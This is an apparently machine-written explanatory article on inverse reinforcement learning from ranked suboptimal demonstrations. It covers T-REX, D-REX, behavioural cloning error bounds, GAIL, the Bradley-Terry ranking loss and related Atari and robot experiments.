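# Learning rewards from ranked suboptimal demonstrations to outperform the demonstrator

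## Why imitation usually stops at the demonstrator's level

Learning from ranked demonstrations is a machine-learning method for teaching an agent a task from mediocre examples. A person or another program attempts the task several times, someone ranks the attempts from worst to best, and an algorithm fits a reward function (a rule that scores situations) to that ranking. The agent then practises to earn as much of the fitted reward as it can. The aim is for it to do the task better than any of the examples, which ordinary imitation seldom achieves.

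In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) collected 12 poor games of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The best game scored 32 points and the average was 14.5. A program that copied these games averaged 13 points. The researchers also fitted a reward to the ranking of the games, using a method they named T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), and the agent they trained on that reward averaged 221.3 points.

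The demonstration games came from snapshots of a reinforcement-learning program, saved at intervals while it was still learning, not from people. Brown and colleagues ranked the games by their true scores but blanked out the score and the remaining lives on the screens they used to fit the reward, so the score reached the learner only as an ordering of 12 games.

### States, policies and returns

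Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (in Breakout, the positions of the paddle, the ball and the surviving bricks), takes an action such as moving left or right, and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule by which it chooses: for every state, a probability for each action. The states that one attempt passes through, sometimes recorded together with the actions, form a trajectory. A reward function r gives each state a number, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is its return. Formal work usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1, so that the expected return of a policy π is

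J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and E is the average over chance. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries actions, observes what they earn, and shifts the policy towards those that earn more.

All of this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor data, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Demonstrations offer a way around this problem. The learner never sees the true reward, meaning the measure of success that the demonstrator cares about, and researchers use it only to score the result.

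*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines a policy as outperforming the demonstrator if its expected return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations. A stricter version requires it to exceed the return of the best demonstration. In the Breakout case, the two thresholds are 14.5 and 32.

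### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning, the most direct form of imitation, treats each state-action pair in the demonstrations as a labelled example and fits a policy that maximises the probability of the demonstrator's actions. The method is still in everyday use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, recommends demonstrations for behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, and notes that they have solved tasks on which competing reinforcement-learning methods failed.

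The cloning objective does not measure success, so a missed ball in the data is one more example to reproduce. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally. When the expert does not, fitting the data more closely reproduces the expert's faults more faithfully. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls demonstration quality a "ceiling" that remains even if the imitation is perfect.

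Clones tend to perform worse than their demonstrators because imitation is rarely perfect. One small mistake can take a clone into a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make further mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the known bound on the resulting loss in performance. If the clone errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, its expected total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. Isolated errors would add only about Tε. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, compounding errors can add up to 100, while isolated errors would add about 0.1. The T²ε bound is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth.

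Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger, in which the demonstrator also supplies the right action for states that the learner reached on its own. On many problems, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, T. This brings the learner closer to the demonstrator, but the goal is still to match the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) later gave a worse result for plain cloning, proving that on some problems with continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints, the error can grow exponentially with T, however long the demonstrations are.

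### Inferring a reward that flatters the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains an agent on that reward. If the demonstrator has the right goal but lacks skill, an agent that recovers the goal should do better. But classical IRL methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal. Given demonstrations of bad driving, they find a reward that favors bad driving, and an agent that maximizes it drives badly too.

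Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 algorithm, which Syed and Schapire analyse in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2008), assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, with unknown weights w. For a car, the features might be speed, collisions and leaving the road. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates. The algorithm finds a policy whose μ lies within a distance ε of the expert's. If the weights are limited in size, the policy's return must also lie within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are, so the apprentice can't do much worse than the expert or much better.

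Syed and Schapire used a small driving simulator to show that imitation can copy a demonstrator's faults. Their deliberately bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also learned to drive slowly, with the same collision and off-road rates.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) analyzed a standard form of IRL that can choose any function of state and action as the reward, with no built-in preference among them. They proved that reinforcement learning on the chosen reward produces a policy that visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. A policy's return is the sum, over all such combinations, of how often it visits each one times the reward there. The learned policy therefore earns the same return as the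 expert under every reward function, including the true one, which may be unknown.

With a finite set of demonstrations, exact matching is impractical, because most combinations never occur in the data. Ho and Ermon therefore built an approximate version, GAIL, from generative adversarial networks, a technique first popular for producing images. GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
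2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell these apart from the demonstrator's.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for whatever the discriminator attributes to the learner.

Once GAIL's discriminator can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, training stops improving the policy. On nine simulated control tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 0.6. Matching the expert is the usual goal in the field, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that imitation is generally not designed to do better. In a comparison on Breakout, Brown and colleagues trained GAIL on ten games played by the agent snapshot that produced the best demonstration,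 but it averaged only 0.28 points.

### When copying does beat the original

Imitation does not always stop at the demonstrator's level, and the best-studied exception comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500.

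The gain comes from how the network picks its moves. A network fitted to many players learns the average of their move probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so a network that samples moves from the average can never beat the best player in the pool, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The proof no longer applies if the network nearly always plays its most probable move, which is called sampling at low temperature. Blunders that vary from player to player each receive little probability, while a sound move that many players find receives a lot, so choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote. In principle, one demonstrator is enough if that player is perfect apart from a share of purely random moves.

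The effect is limited because voting removes scattered mistakes but cannot supply a skill that everyone in the pool lacks. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They also found that moves varied less in the stronger group's games.

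Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect with simulated experts writing about an invented world. Each expert had only a fifth of the facts right, yet a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, which a vote preserves. A model can still outperform its sources if they write mostly about what they know, or if it can combine facts that no single source has in full. The 12 Breakout games do not seem to fit any of these cases. They came from successive stages of one program that could not yet play well, and the model that imitated them scored below their average.

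Exploration can also take an imitator past the demonstrator's level. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025) added two bonuses to imitation, one for uncertain actions and one for states unlike those in the demonstrations, and got better-than-expert results on Atari games and simulated robots. But a state's novelty doesn't indicate what the demonstrator wanted, so this can only work where unfamiliar states tend to be good.

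Syed and Schapire used prior knowledge instead. They assumed that the designer knows the sign of each feature's effect, for example, that speed is good and collisions are bad. They then set up a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses weights with those signs to minimize the apprentice's margin over the expert. If v* is that margin when both sides play optimally, the learned policy's return is at least the expert's plus v*, less a small error. Since v* is never negative, the apprentice is guaranteed to do no worse than the expert, apart from that error. Strict improvement requires v* to be above zero, which happens, for instance, if some policy beats the expert on every feature. In the simulator, the new algorithm learned from the same bad expert to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

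Syed and Schapire show that the improvement came from knowing whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who does not know this can enter a feature twice, once as it is and once negated. Doing so for every feature forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

### From justifying demonstrations to explaining a ranking

A ranking can indicate which features should raise or lower the reward, without anyone listing them by hand. Whatever becomes more common from the worst attempt to the best probably raises it, and whatever becomes rarer probably lowers it. With T-REX, Brown and colleagues look for a reward that explains the ranking of the demonstrations, rather than one that justifies the demonstrations, as in standard IRL. They train a neural network to assign a higher total reward to a higher-ranked trajectory than to a lower-ranked one.

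If two demonstrated Breakout games scored 10 and 30, a reward that justifies the better game has to make 30 close to the best possible result, while a reward that explains the ranking only has to put the second game above the first. A reward for each broken brick does that, and it also puts a 200-point game above both, though nobody has demonstrated one. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which is a long-standing problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). That reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it justifies any set of demonstrations, but it can't explain the ranking because it gives both games the same value.

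Researchers had trained agents from comparisons well before 2019. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where an expert can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate what the swarm should do, but can still say which of two attempts looks better. The agent shows a new behaviour, the expert compares it with the best so far, and the agent updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before trying again. The estimate is a weighted sum over the situations in which the agent spent its time. About two dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated problems.

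Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward network learned to predict their choices while the agent trained on the network's current rewards, and people kept comparing new clips of the agent's behaviour. They had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience, and most of the standard tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

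T-REX learns a reward in the same way, but from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations and without human feedback while the agent trains. This avoids the thousands of comparisons that the earlier method needed on Atari. It also removes a safeguard, because Christiano and colleagues had found that feedback during training keeps the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

### What imitation had been protecting

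A cloned policy has no reward to exploit. It can make mistakes, and those mistakes can compound, but no part of the procedure searches for them. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward searches for whatever behaviour the reward function scores highest. To outperform the demonstrator, it has to search beyond the demonstrations, where the ranking constrains the reward least. This search makes a large difference for safety. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* questions why researchers classify IRL as imitation at all, given that it has to run reinforcement learning as a subroutine.

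If the 30-point Breakout game also lasted longer than the other one, a reward for staying alive would explain the ranking as well as a reward for breaking bricks. An agent trained on the survival reward might learn to keep the ball in play while hitting as few bricks as possible. Something similar happened in the table-tennis game Pong, where Brown and colleagues report that the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. The agent still beat its best demonstration, losing by 2 points on average where the demonstration had lost by 6, so the final score alone would not have revealed the fault.

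Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a more cautious goal, an agent that plays a video game as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't. T-REX imposes no such limit, and its Breakout agent could hardly have reached 221 points by staying close to games that never passed 32. The demonstrations influence the agent only through the learned reward. Whether this keeps the agent grounded in what the demonstrator did and judged, or again lets it exploit a flawed reward, depends first on how the reward is fitted.

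## Fitting a reward to ranked demonstrations

T-REX first fits a reward using ordinary supervised learning. It trains a neural network on recordings of the attempts and an ordering of them, and the trained network assigns a number to any state. Several small choices in this stage affect the learned reward.

### Where the ranking comes from

The demonstrator can rank by any method, and Brown and colleagues tried three. In most of their experiments, they sorted the trajectories by true score. This is convenient for research, but someone who can compute the true score has little need to learn a reward. They also ranked human play by true score, using games from a public Atari archive. They dropped games with duplicate scores and kept 12 for each of five titles.

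Human judgement is the more realistic source of rankings. For each game, Brown and colleagues showed all 66 pairs of the twelve demonstrations as side-by-side videos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with a short description of the game's goal. Workers picked the better video or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and kept the most common one, discarding pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" was the most common answer. This left 54 to 59 pairs per game. Their labels matched the true scores 59% of the time for the racing game Enduro and 88% for Breakout, with the other games in between. Some workers may have clicked at random, and none had produced the demonstrations, so a demonstrator who ranks their own attempts should do better.

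Comparing every pair of 12 recordings takes only 66 judgements, whereas an earlier system that combined demonstrations with questions during training used about 3,400. If the person's judgements are consistent, they can sort the recordings with about 30 comparisons, and the remaining judgements follow from the order.

A learner's own history can also serve as a ranking. For their simulated robots, Brown and colleagues treated each demonstration the learning program produced as better than every earlier one. This requires no human judgment, but some pairs are ranked wrongly because a learner's performance sometimes drops during training. Another automatic method deliberately produces worse trajectories by adding random actions.

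The fitting procedure uses only pairwise comparisons, so the judgements don't have to form a consistent order. If a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the procedure still runs and produces a reward that is a compromise between the three preferences.

### From an ordering to a loss

Write r(s) for the number that the network gives to state s, and J(τ) for the sum of those numbers over a trajectory τ, here without a discount. The goal is J(τᵢ) < J(τⱼ) whenever τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. A bare inequality is hard to optimize by small adjustments, so T-REX replaces it with a probability from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

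P(τⱼ beats τᵢ) = exp J(τⱼ) / ( exp J(τᵢ) + exp J(τⱼ) )

Only the difference between the two returns matters. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.881, and a lead of 4 gives 0.982. The loss adds up the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ:

L = − Σ log P(τⱼ beats τᵢ)

A pair with equal returns contributes 0.693 to the loss. A pair whose returns differ by 2 contributes 0.127 if the order is right and 2.127 if it is wrong.

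This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with two classes, "the first trajectory is better" and "the second is better". Unusually, the classifier must compare the trajectories by scoring each state separately and adding up the scores. These per-state scores are the reward function. For pairs that a person considers equal, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* suggests a target of one half for each class, which moves the two returns closer together.

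Each gradient step raises the reward of every state in the better trajectory and lowers the reward of every state in the worse one, with the same weight, 1 − P, on every state. Pairs that the network already orders correctly with confidence therefore have almost no effect. The changes cancel out for states that appear equally often in better and worse trajectories. Over many pairs, the network learns to reward whatever distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, whether or not it caused the difference.

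Fitting the reward requires no environment. Many earlier IRL methods evaluate a candidate reward by working out how an optimal agent would behave under it, so they repeatedly solve a reinforcement-learning problem. Brown and colleagues point out in their second 2019 paper that T-REX removes this step, leaving a supervised-learning problem. The fit therefore takes little compute, but the first stage doesn't test what an agent would do to maximize the reward.

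One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw two trajectories of different rank.
2. Cut a snippet of the same length from each.
3. Run every observation in both snippets through the network, and add up the outputs for each snippet.
4. Compute the loss, with the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as the correct answer, and adjust the network.

### Snippets and where they start

Sixty-six labelled pairs are too few to train a network that takes images as input, but cutting the trajectories into snippets produces many more. A robot trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different snippets of 50 steps, so one pair of trajectories yields about 900,000 pairs of snippets. Each snippet pair takes the label of the trajectory pair it came from. Many of these labels are wrong, because the snippet from the better trajectory is sometimes the worse of the two. The procedure relies on these errors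 averaging out. The extra pairs add no new human judgement, since all 900,000 labels come from a single comparison.

On Atari, Brown and colleagues required the snippet from the better game to start at the same time step as the snippet from the worse game or later (tᵢ ≤ tⱼ, where i is the worse game and j the better). Without this rule, the training data would include pairs in which the last seconds of a poor Breakout game, with many bricks gone, are labelled as worse than the opening of a good game, with the wall intact. They found that the rule led to better results than random starting points.

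The rule also favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, because it means the better snippet tends to come from a later moment. DI-engine's *TREX*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, adopts the rule on the grounds that later states are usually better than earlier ones. The Breakout reward fits this pattern. Among the screens that Brown and colleagues searched, the one with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing and the ball heading for another, while the one with the lowest had none missing. Such a reward seems to reflect how far the game has progressed more than whether a brick is breaking at that moment.

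Elapsed time is a reasonable proxy for progress only while the demonstrator is making progress. *Robometer* (2026) describes a general reward model for robots that combines comparisons between trajectories with an explicit progress target. At frame t of a recording with T frames, the target is t/T, which the model predicts as one of ten bins. Some human operators kept recording for several frames after finishing the task, and the target would have counted those idle frames as progress. The developers therefore inspected ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended.

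For Enduro, rewards fitted to short snippets produced an agent that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues used nearly complete games. They made varied copies of the same few games by cropping up to five frames from the start and keeping only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame of the rest.

### What the network can see

Brown and colleagues hid the score because the network might otherwise rely only on it, for example by learning to recognize how many digits it has. They also hid the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers in the submarine game Seaquest, the car's position in the race in Enduro, and the number of enemy ships left in the shooting game Beam Rider. This brings in some human knowledge besides the ranking, because a person has to notice which parts of the screen would reveal which demonstration ranks higher.

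The reward depends only on states, so it can be learned from video of someone playing, without the action labels that ordinary behavioural cloning needs. But it can't directly penalize the effort behind an action. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues added the simulator's standard penalty on joint forces to the learned reward. They also checked that an agent trained on the penalty alone did not learn to move forward.

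When logs include actions, the same loss can fit a reward for each state-action pair. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses this form of T-REX on ranked trajectories of AI agents doing business tasks. Its second stage learns a policy from the stored data, without further trial and error.

To limit overfitting on the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs and used their average output as the reward. They first divided each network's output by its standard deviation, since the networks can differ in scale. Averaging reduces an error made by only one network to a fifth of its size, but an error caused by the demonstrations will probably appear in all five.

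The main settings were as follows.

| | Simulated robots | Atari except Enduro | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 9 to 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Training pairs | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Length of each piece | 50 steps | 50 to 100 observations | nearly the whole game, thinned |
| Input | state of the robot | four successive frames | four successive frames |
| Networks | five, averaged | one | one |
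| Layers | three of 256 units | four convolutional, then 64 units | four convolutional, then 64 units |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

### Two rewards with the same loss

Different rewards can fit the same ranking. For example, trajectory A lasts 100 steps and scores 2 points, B lasts 200 steps and scores 4, and C lasts 300 steps and scores 6. The ranking puts C first and A last. A reward of 1 per point fits this ranking, but so does a reward of 0.02 per step, regardless of what happens in the step.

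Both candidates give A, B and C returns of 2, 4 and 6, so every term of the loss comes out the same:

| Pair | Difference in return | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| C over B | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| C over A | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Total | | | 0.272 |

No amount of training on these three whole trajectories can favour one reward over the other.

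The loss does not determine the scale of the reward either. Doubling either candidate gives returns of 4, 8 and 12 and cuts the loss from 0.272 to 0.037. Once the reward ranks every pair correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so its scale depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights.

Now suppose the example uses snippets, and points arrive evenly, one every 50 steps. Any 50-step snippet then contains exactly one point, and both candidates give it a return of 1. Every pair has a probability of 0.5, so neither candidate explains the rankings. Under the timing rule, a reward that grows with the points scored so far fits better, because the higher-ranked snippet tends to start later. But a reward that grows with elapsed time fits about as well if the network can infer the time from the screen, so the ambiguity between scoring and lasting remains in another form.

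When two snippets have equal length, adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes both returns by the same amount, so it never affects the comparison. The data therefore also can't determine whether an uneventful step should earn a slightly positive or slightly negative reward. In a game that can end early, the sign of that reward may decide whether an agent gains by prolonging the game.

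Distinguishing the two original candidates requires a demonstration in which length and points do not rise together. For example, a trajectory D could last 400 steps, earn 1 point and rank last. When whole trajectories are compared, the three pairs that include D add 0.37 to the loss of the reward for points and 12.1 to the loss of the reward for steps. This one long, bad attempt does more to distinguish the candidates than any number of further attempts in which length and points rise together.

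The choice of pairs matters too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which every comparison is correct but the T-REX loss still selects the wrong reward. An agent chooses once among three actions, and the first is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two others nearly always take the second, and a fourth always takes the third. The data contain three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. If the rewards of the three actions can't be negative and must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when the second action has a reward of 1 and the first has 0, because that reward best fits two of the three comparisons.

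This example depends on the fixed total, which T-REX doesn't impose, and on missing comparisons. A complete ranking would also place the good demonstrator above the two mediocre ones, and adding those two pairs puts all the reward on the first action. A reward learned from only a few comparisons can therefore be misleading even if every comparison is correct.

### Using how much better one attempt is

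A ranking omits the size of the differences between demonstrations. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) argues that the Bradley-Terry model misses "how much more preferable" one option is. In its example grid, one route stays on good squares and two others cross bad ones, with one kind of bad square only slightly worse than the other. The first route is far better than the other two, which are nearly equal, but a list of pairwise preferences does not record these differences.

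If trajectory C in the earlier example had lasted 210 steps instead of 300, the reward for steps would give returns of 2, 4 and 4.2, and the reward for points would still give 2, 4 and 6. Both rewards would still rank the trajectories correctly. But if a person added that C beats B by as much as B beats A, that would rule out the reward for steps. This extra information would not help in the original example, because both rewards give the same gaps there.

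*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) collects such information with a slider, on which people mark how strongly they prefer one robot trajectory to another. The slider improved learning significantly over simple choices, both in simulation and in a user study, although people found simple choices slightly easier to make.

Ratings are another option. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that a rating can show that two attempts are both bad, while a comparison between them can't. Its method, R4, draws one trajectory from each rating class, computes the learned returns and ranks them with a smooth approximation of sorting. It then penalizes the mean squared difference between the trajectories' ranks and their ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about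 0.67.

Eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated robot tasks, using between 4 and 12 classes. Agents trained on the R4 rewards learned faster and scored higher than agents trained with an earlier rating method. But these ratings still convey order, not distance. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the rewards that minimize their loss are exactly those that order the classes correctly, so both candidates in the three-trajectory example would minimize it.

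Work on language models has put the strength of preference directly into the Bradley-Terry loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways of doing so. Let d be the learned lead of the preferred answer and m the strength that a person assigned, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. The margin version replaces d with d − m, so the lead has to exceed m before the loss becomes small. The scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by m. If a person calls an answer much better and the model gives it a lead of only 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead puts the answer behind by 3, the losses are 6.0 and 9.1. The scaled version penalizes a correct but modest lead less, and penalizes a confident mistake more on clear cases, where human labels are most reliable.

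*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also describes multiplying the loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart two answers are in labelled quality. Neither formula is specific to text, so the T-REX loss could use the same weights if someone supplied them.

Known gaps also exclude rewards that barely distinguish between behaviours. Kim and colleagues show that minimum gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.1, and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, then the best and worst possible policies must differ by at least 0.3 under any reward consistent with both gaps.

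Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, estimate the gaps without asking anyone. They start from a cloned policy and replace different shares of its actions with random ones, on the assumption that more noise means worse play. They further assume that the difference in return between two trajectories is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them. For noise levels εᵢ and εⱼ and a game with |A| possible actions, that distance is

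Dist = |εᵢ − εⱼ| · (1 − 1/|A|)

With four actions, policies with no noise and 25% noise lie 0.19 apart, and policies with no noise and 100% noise lie 0.75 apart.

Fitting differences in return directly to these distances would require a conversion factor, and Li and colleagues saw no good way to choose one. They used the distances to shape the network's internal features instead. The technique, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar features to similar examples. If X is the feature vector of one snippet and Xₙ that of a snippet from noise level n, the distance loss is

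L_d = − Σₙ (1 − Distₙ) · log [ exp(X·Xₙ/ρ) / Σₗ exp(X·Xₗ/ρ) ]

where Distₙ is the distance between the two policies, the sum over l runs over all the snippets in the comparison, and ρ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Snippets from similar policies get a weight near 1, which pulls their features together. The full objective is L_d + λ·L_r, where L_r is the T-REX ranking loss and λ was 0.1 in most experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the distances affect it only indirectly.

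To test the distance term, Li and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else. Without it, the average true return fell from about 4,960 to 1,898 on a simulated running robot and from 2,073 to 1,421 on a hopping one. The term made almost no difference on Breakout (262 points with it, 261 without), and the agent did slightly better without it on Pong. These are averages over three training runs, with a wide spread on some games.

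Li and colleagues prove less about the distances than the assumption requires. They establish an upper limit on how much two policies can differ in return, which is small when the policies are close together. Policies far apart may still earn nearly the same return, for instance if the random actions come at moments when they don't affect it. The distance measures how much noise was added, so it reflects a difference in quality only to the extent that more noise steadily makes play worse.

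## Ranking demonstrations automatically by adding noise

If random actions reliably make play worse, researchers can also use them to produce a ranking when nobody has ranked the demonstrations. The demonstrator may be unavailable, or the recordings may be too similar for people to rank. Brown and colleagues developed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) for these cases. It generates worse trajectories from a few unranked demonstrations. Agents trained on its rewards outscored the best demonstration on eight of nine benchmark tasks.

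### From a clone to a hundred ranked trajectories

D-REX works as follows:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a list of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step, the noisy clone takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the original clone.
3. Run the noisy clone K times at each level and record the trajectories.
4. Label each trajectory as better than every trajectory made with more noise. Two trajectories from the same level count as equal.
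5. Fit a reward to these labels with the T-REX loss.
6. Train a new agent on that reward by reinforcement learning.

The clone only produces material for the reward, and the final agent doesn't have to resemble it. Unlike T-REX, the procedure needs the demonstrator's actions as well as the states, because it starts with cloning. It also needs somewhere to run the clone. Brown and colleagues used these settings:

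| | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1, of 1,000 steps | 10 |
| Noise levels | 20, from 0 to 0.95 in equal steps | 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 |
| Runs per level | 5 | 20 |
| Ranked trajectories | 100 | 100 |
| Snippet pairs | 5,000 for each of three networks | 40,000 |
| Snippet length | up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames, keeping every fourth |

For Atari they also placed a few recordings of an idle player at the bottom of the ranking.

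As in T-REX, the network learns the reward from what changes along the ranking. In Breakout, a noisier clone misses the ball more often and breaks fewer bricks, so the network learns to assign higher reward to broken bricks.

Noise also disrupts the demonstrator's habits, including bad ones. The deliberately bad driver in Syed and Schapire's simulator aimed for other cars. A clone of that driver would probably hit fewer cars with random steering added, so D-REX would rank the driver's own collisions above the noisy clone's driving and learn to reward crashing. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to do the task. But a sincere demonstrator who always takes an unnecessary detour poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A person ranking several attempts could rank those with detours lower, whereas D-REX treats whatever the demonstrator does consistently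 as part of the goal.

### How many wrong actions the noise adds

Brown and colleagues support the ranking with a calculation of how often the noisy clone errs. Suppose each state has one best action out of |A| possible ones, and the clone picks it with probability β. There are two ways for the noisy clone to go wrong:

- If the clone would have chosen the best action, the noisy version errs only when a random action replaces that choice and is not the best one. The probability of this is ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.
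- If the clone would have chosen a wrong action, the noisy version errs when no replacement happens, or when the random replacement is also wrong. The probability is 1 − ε + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

Weighting these by β and 1 − β gives the overall chance of a wrong action:

p(ε) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|

With many possible actions, (|A| − 1)/|A| is close to 1, and the formula simplifies to

p(ε) ≈ 1 − β(1 − ε)

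A clone with β = 0.6 that acts for 1,000 steps is therefore expected to make 400 errors without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. Chance moves these totals by only about 15 in either direction, so the counts at the three levels practically never overlap.

Neighbouring noise levels are harder to rank correctly. On the robot tasks they differ by 0.05, which adds 30 expected errors over 1,000 steps, and the noisier run would contain fewer errors about 7% of the time. In a 50-step snippet, the same gap adds 1.5 expected errors, and the label would be wrong about a third of the time. Brown and colleagues found that reward learning was more stable when they discarded robot pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. At a gap of 0.3, the label for a pair of 50-step snippets would be wrong about 2% of the time.

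The simplified formula hides a condition. The exact one can also be written as

p(ε) = (1 − β) + ε(β − 1/|A|)

so errors increase with noise only if β is greater than 1/|A|, meaning that the clone picks the best action more often than chance. With four actions and β = 0.6, the expected errors rise from 400 to 750. With β = 0.2 they fall from 800 to 750, and D-REX would rank the trajectories backwards.

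### When more noise does not mean worse play

The calculation assumes that β is the same in every state, that states are independent and that every error matters equally. None of these assumptions holds in a real task, where an early mistake changes every later state and some mistakes are harmless.

To account for compounding errors, Brown and colleagues replace the clone's error rate with p(ε) in the bound by Ross and colleagues. The loss relative to an expert is then at most T²·p(ε). This bound grows with the noise, but that does not show that the loss itself grows. The bound is also too loose to be informative here. With β = 0.6 and T = 1,000, it is 400,000 before any noise is added, although the total loss can't exceed 1,000 if the loss per step is at most 1.

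The better evidence comes from experiments in which Brown and colleagues measured the true return of noisy clones on two robot tasks and seven Atari games. With little noise, the clones performed about as well as the average demonstration. As noise increased, their average return declined almost steadily to the level of random play.

Clones with no randomness were an exception because they often got stuck in Atari games. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone that never presses it waits forever. A little noise gets the game going again, so the Atari noise schedule starts at 0.02.

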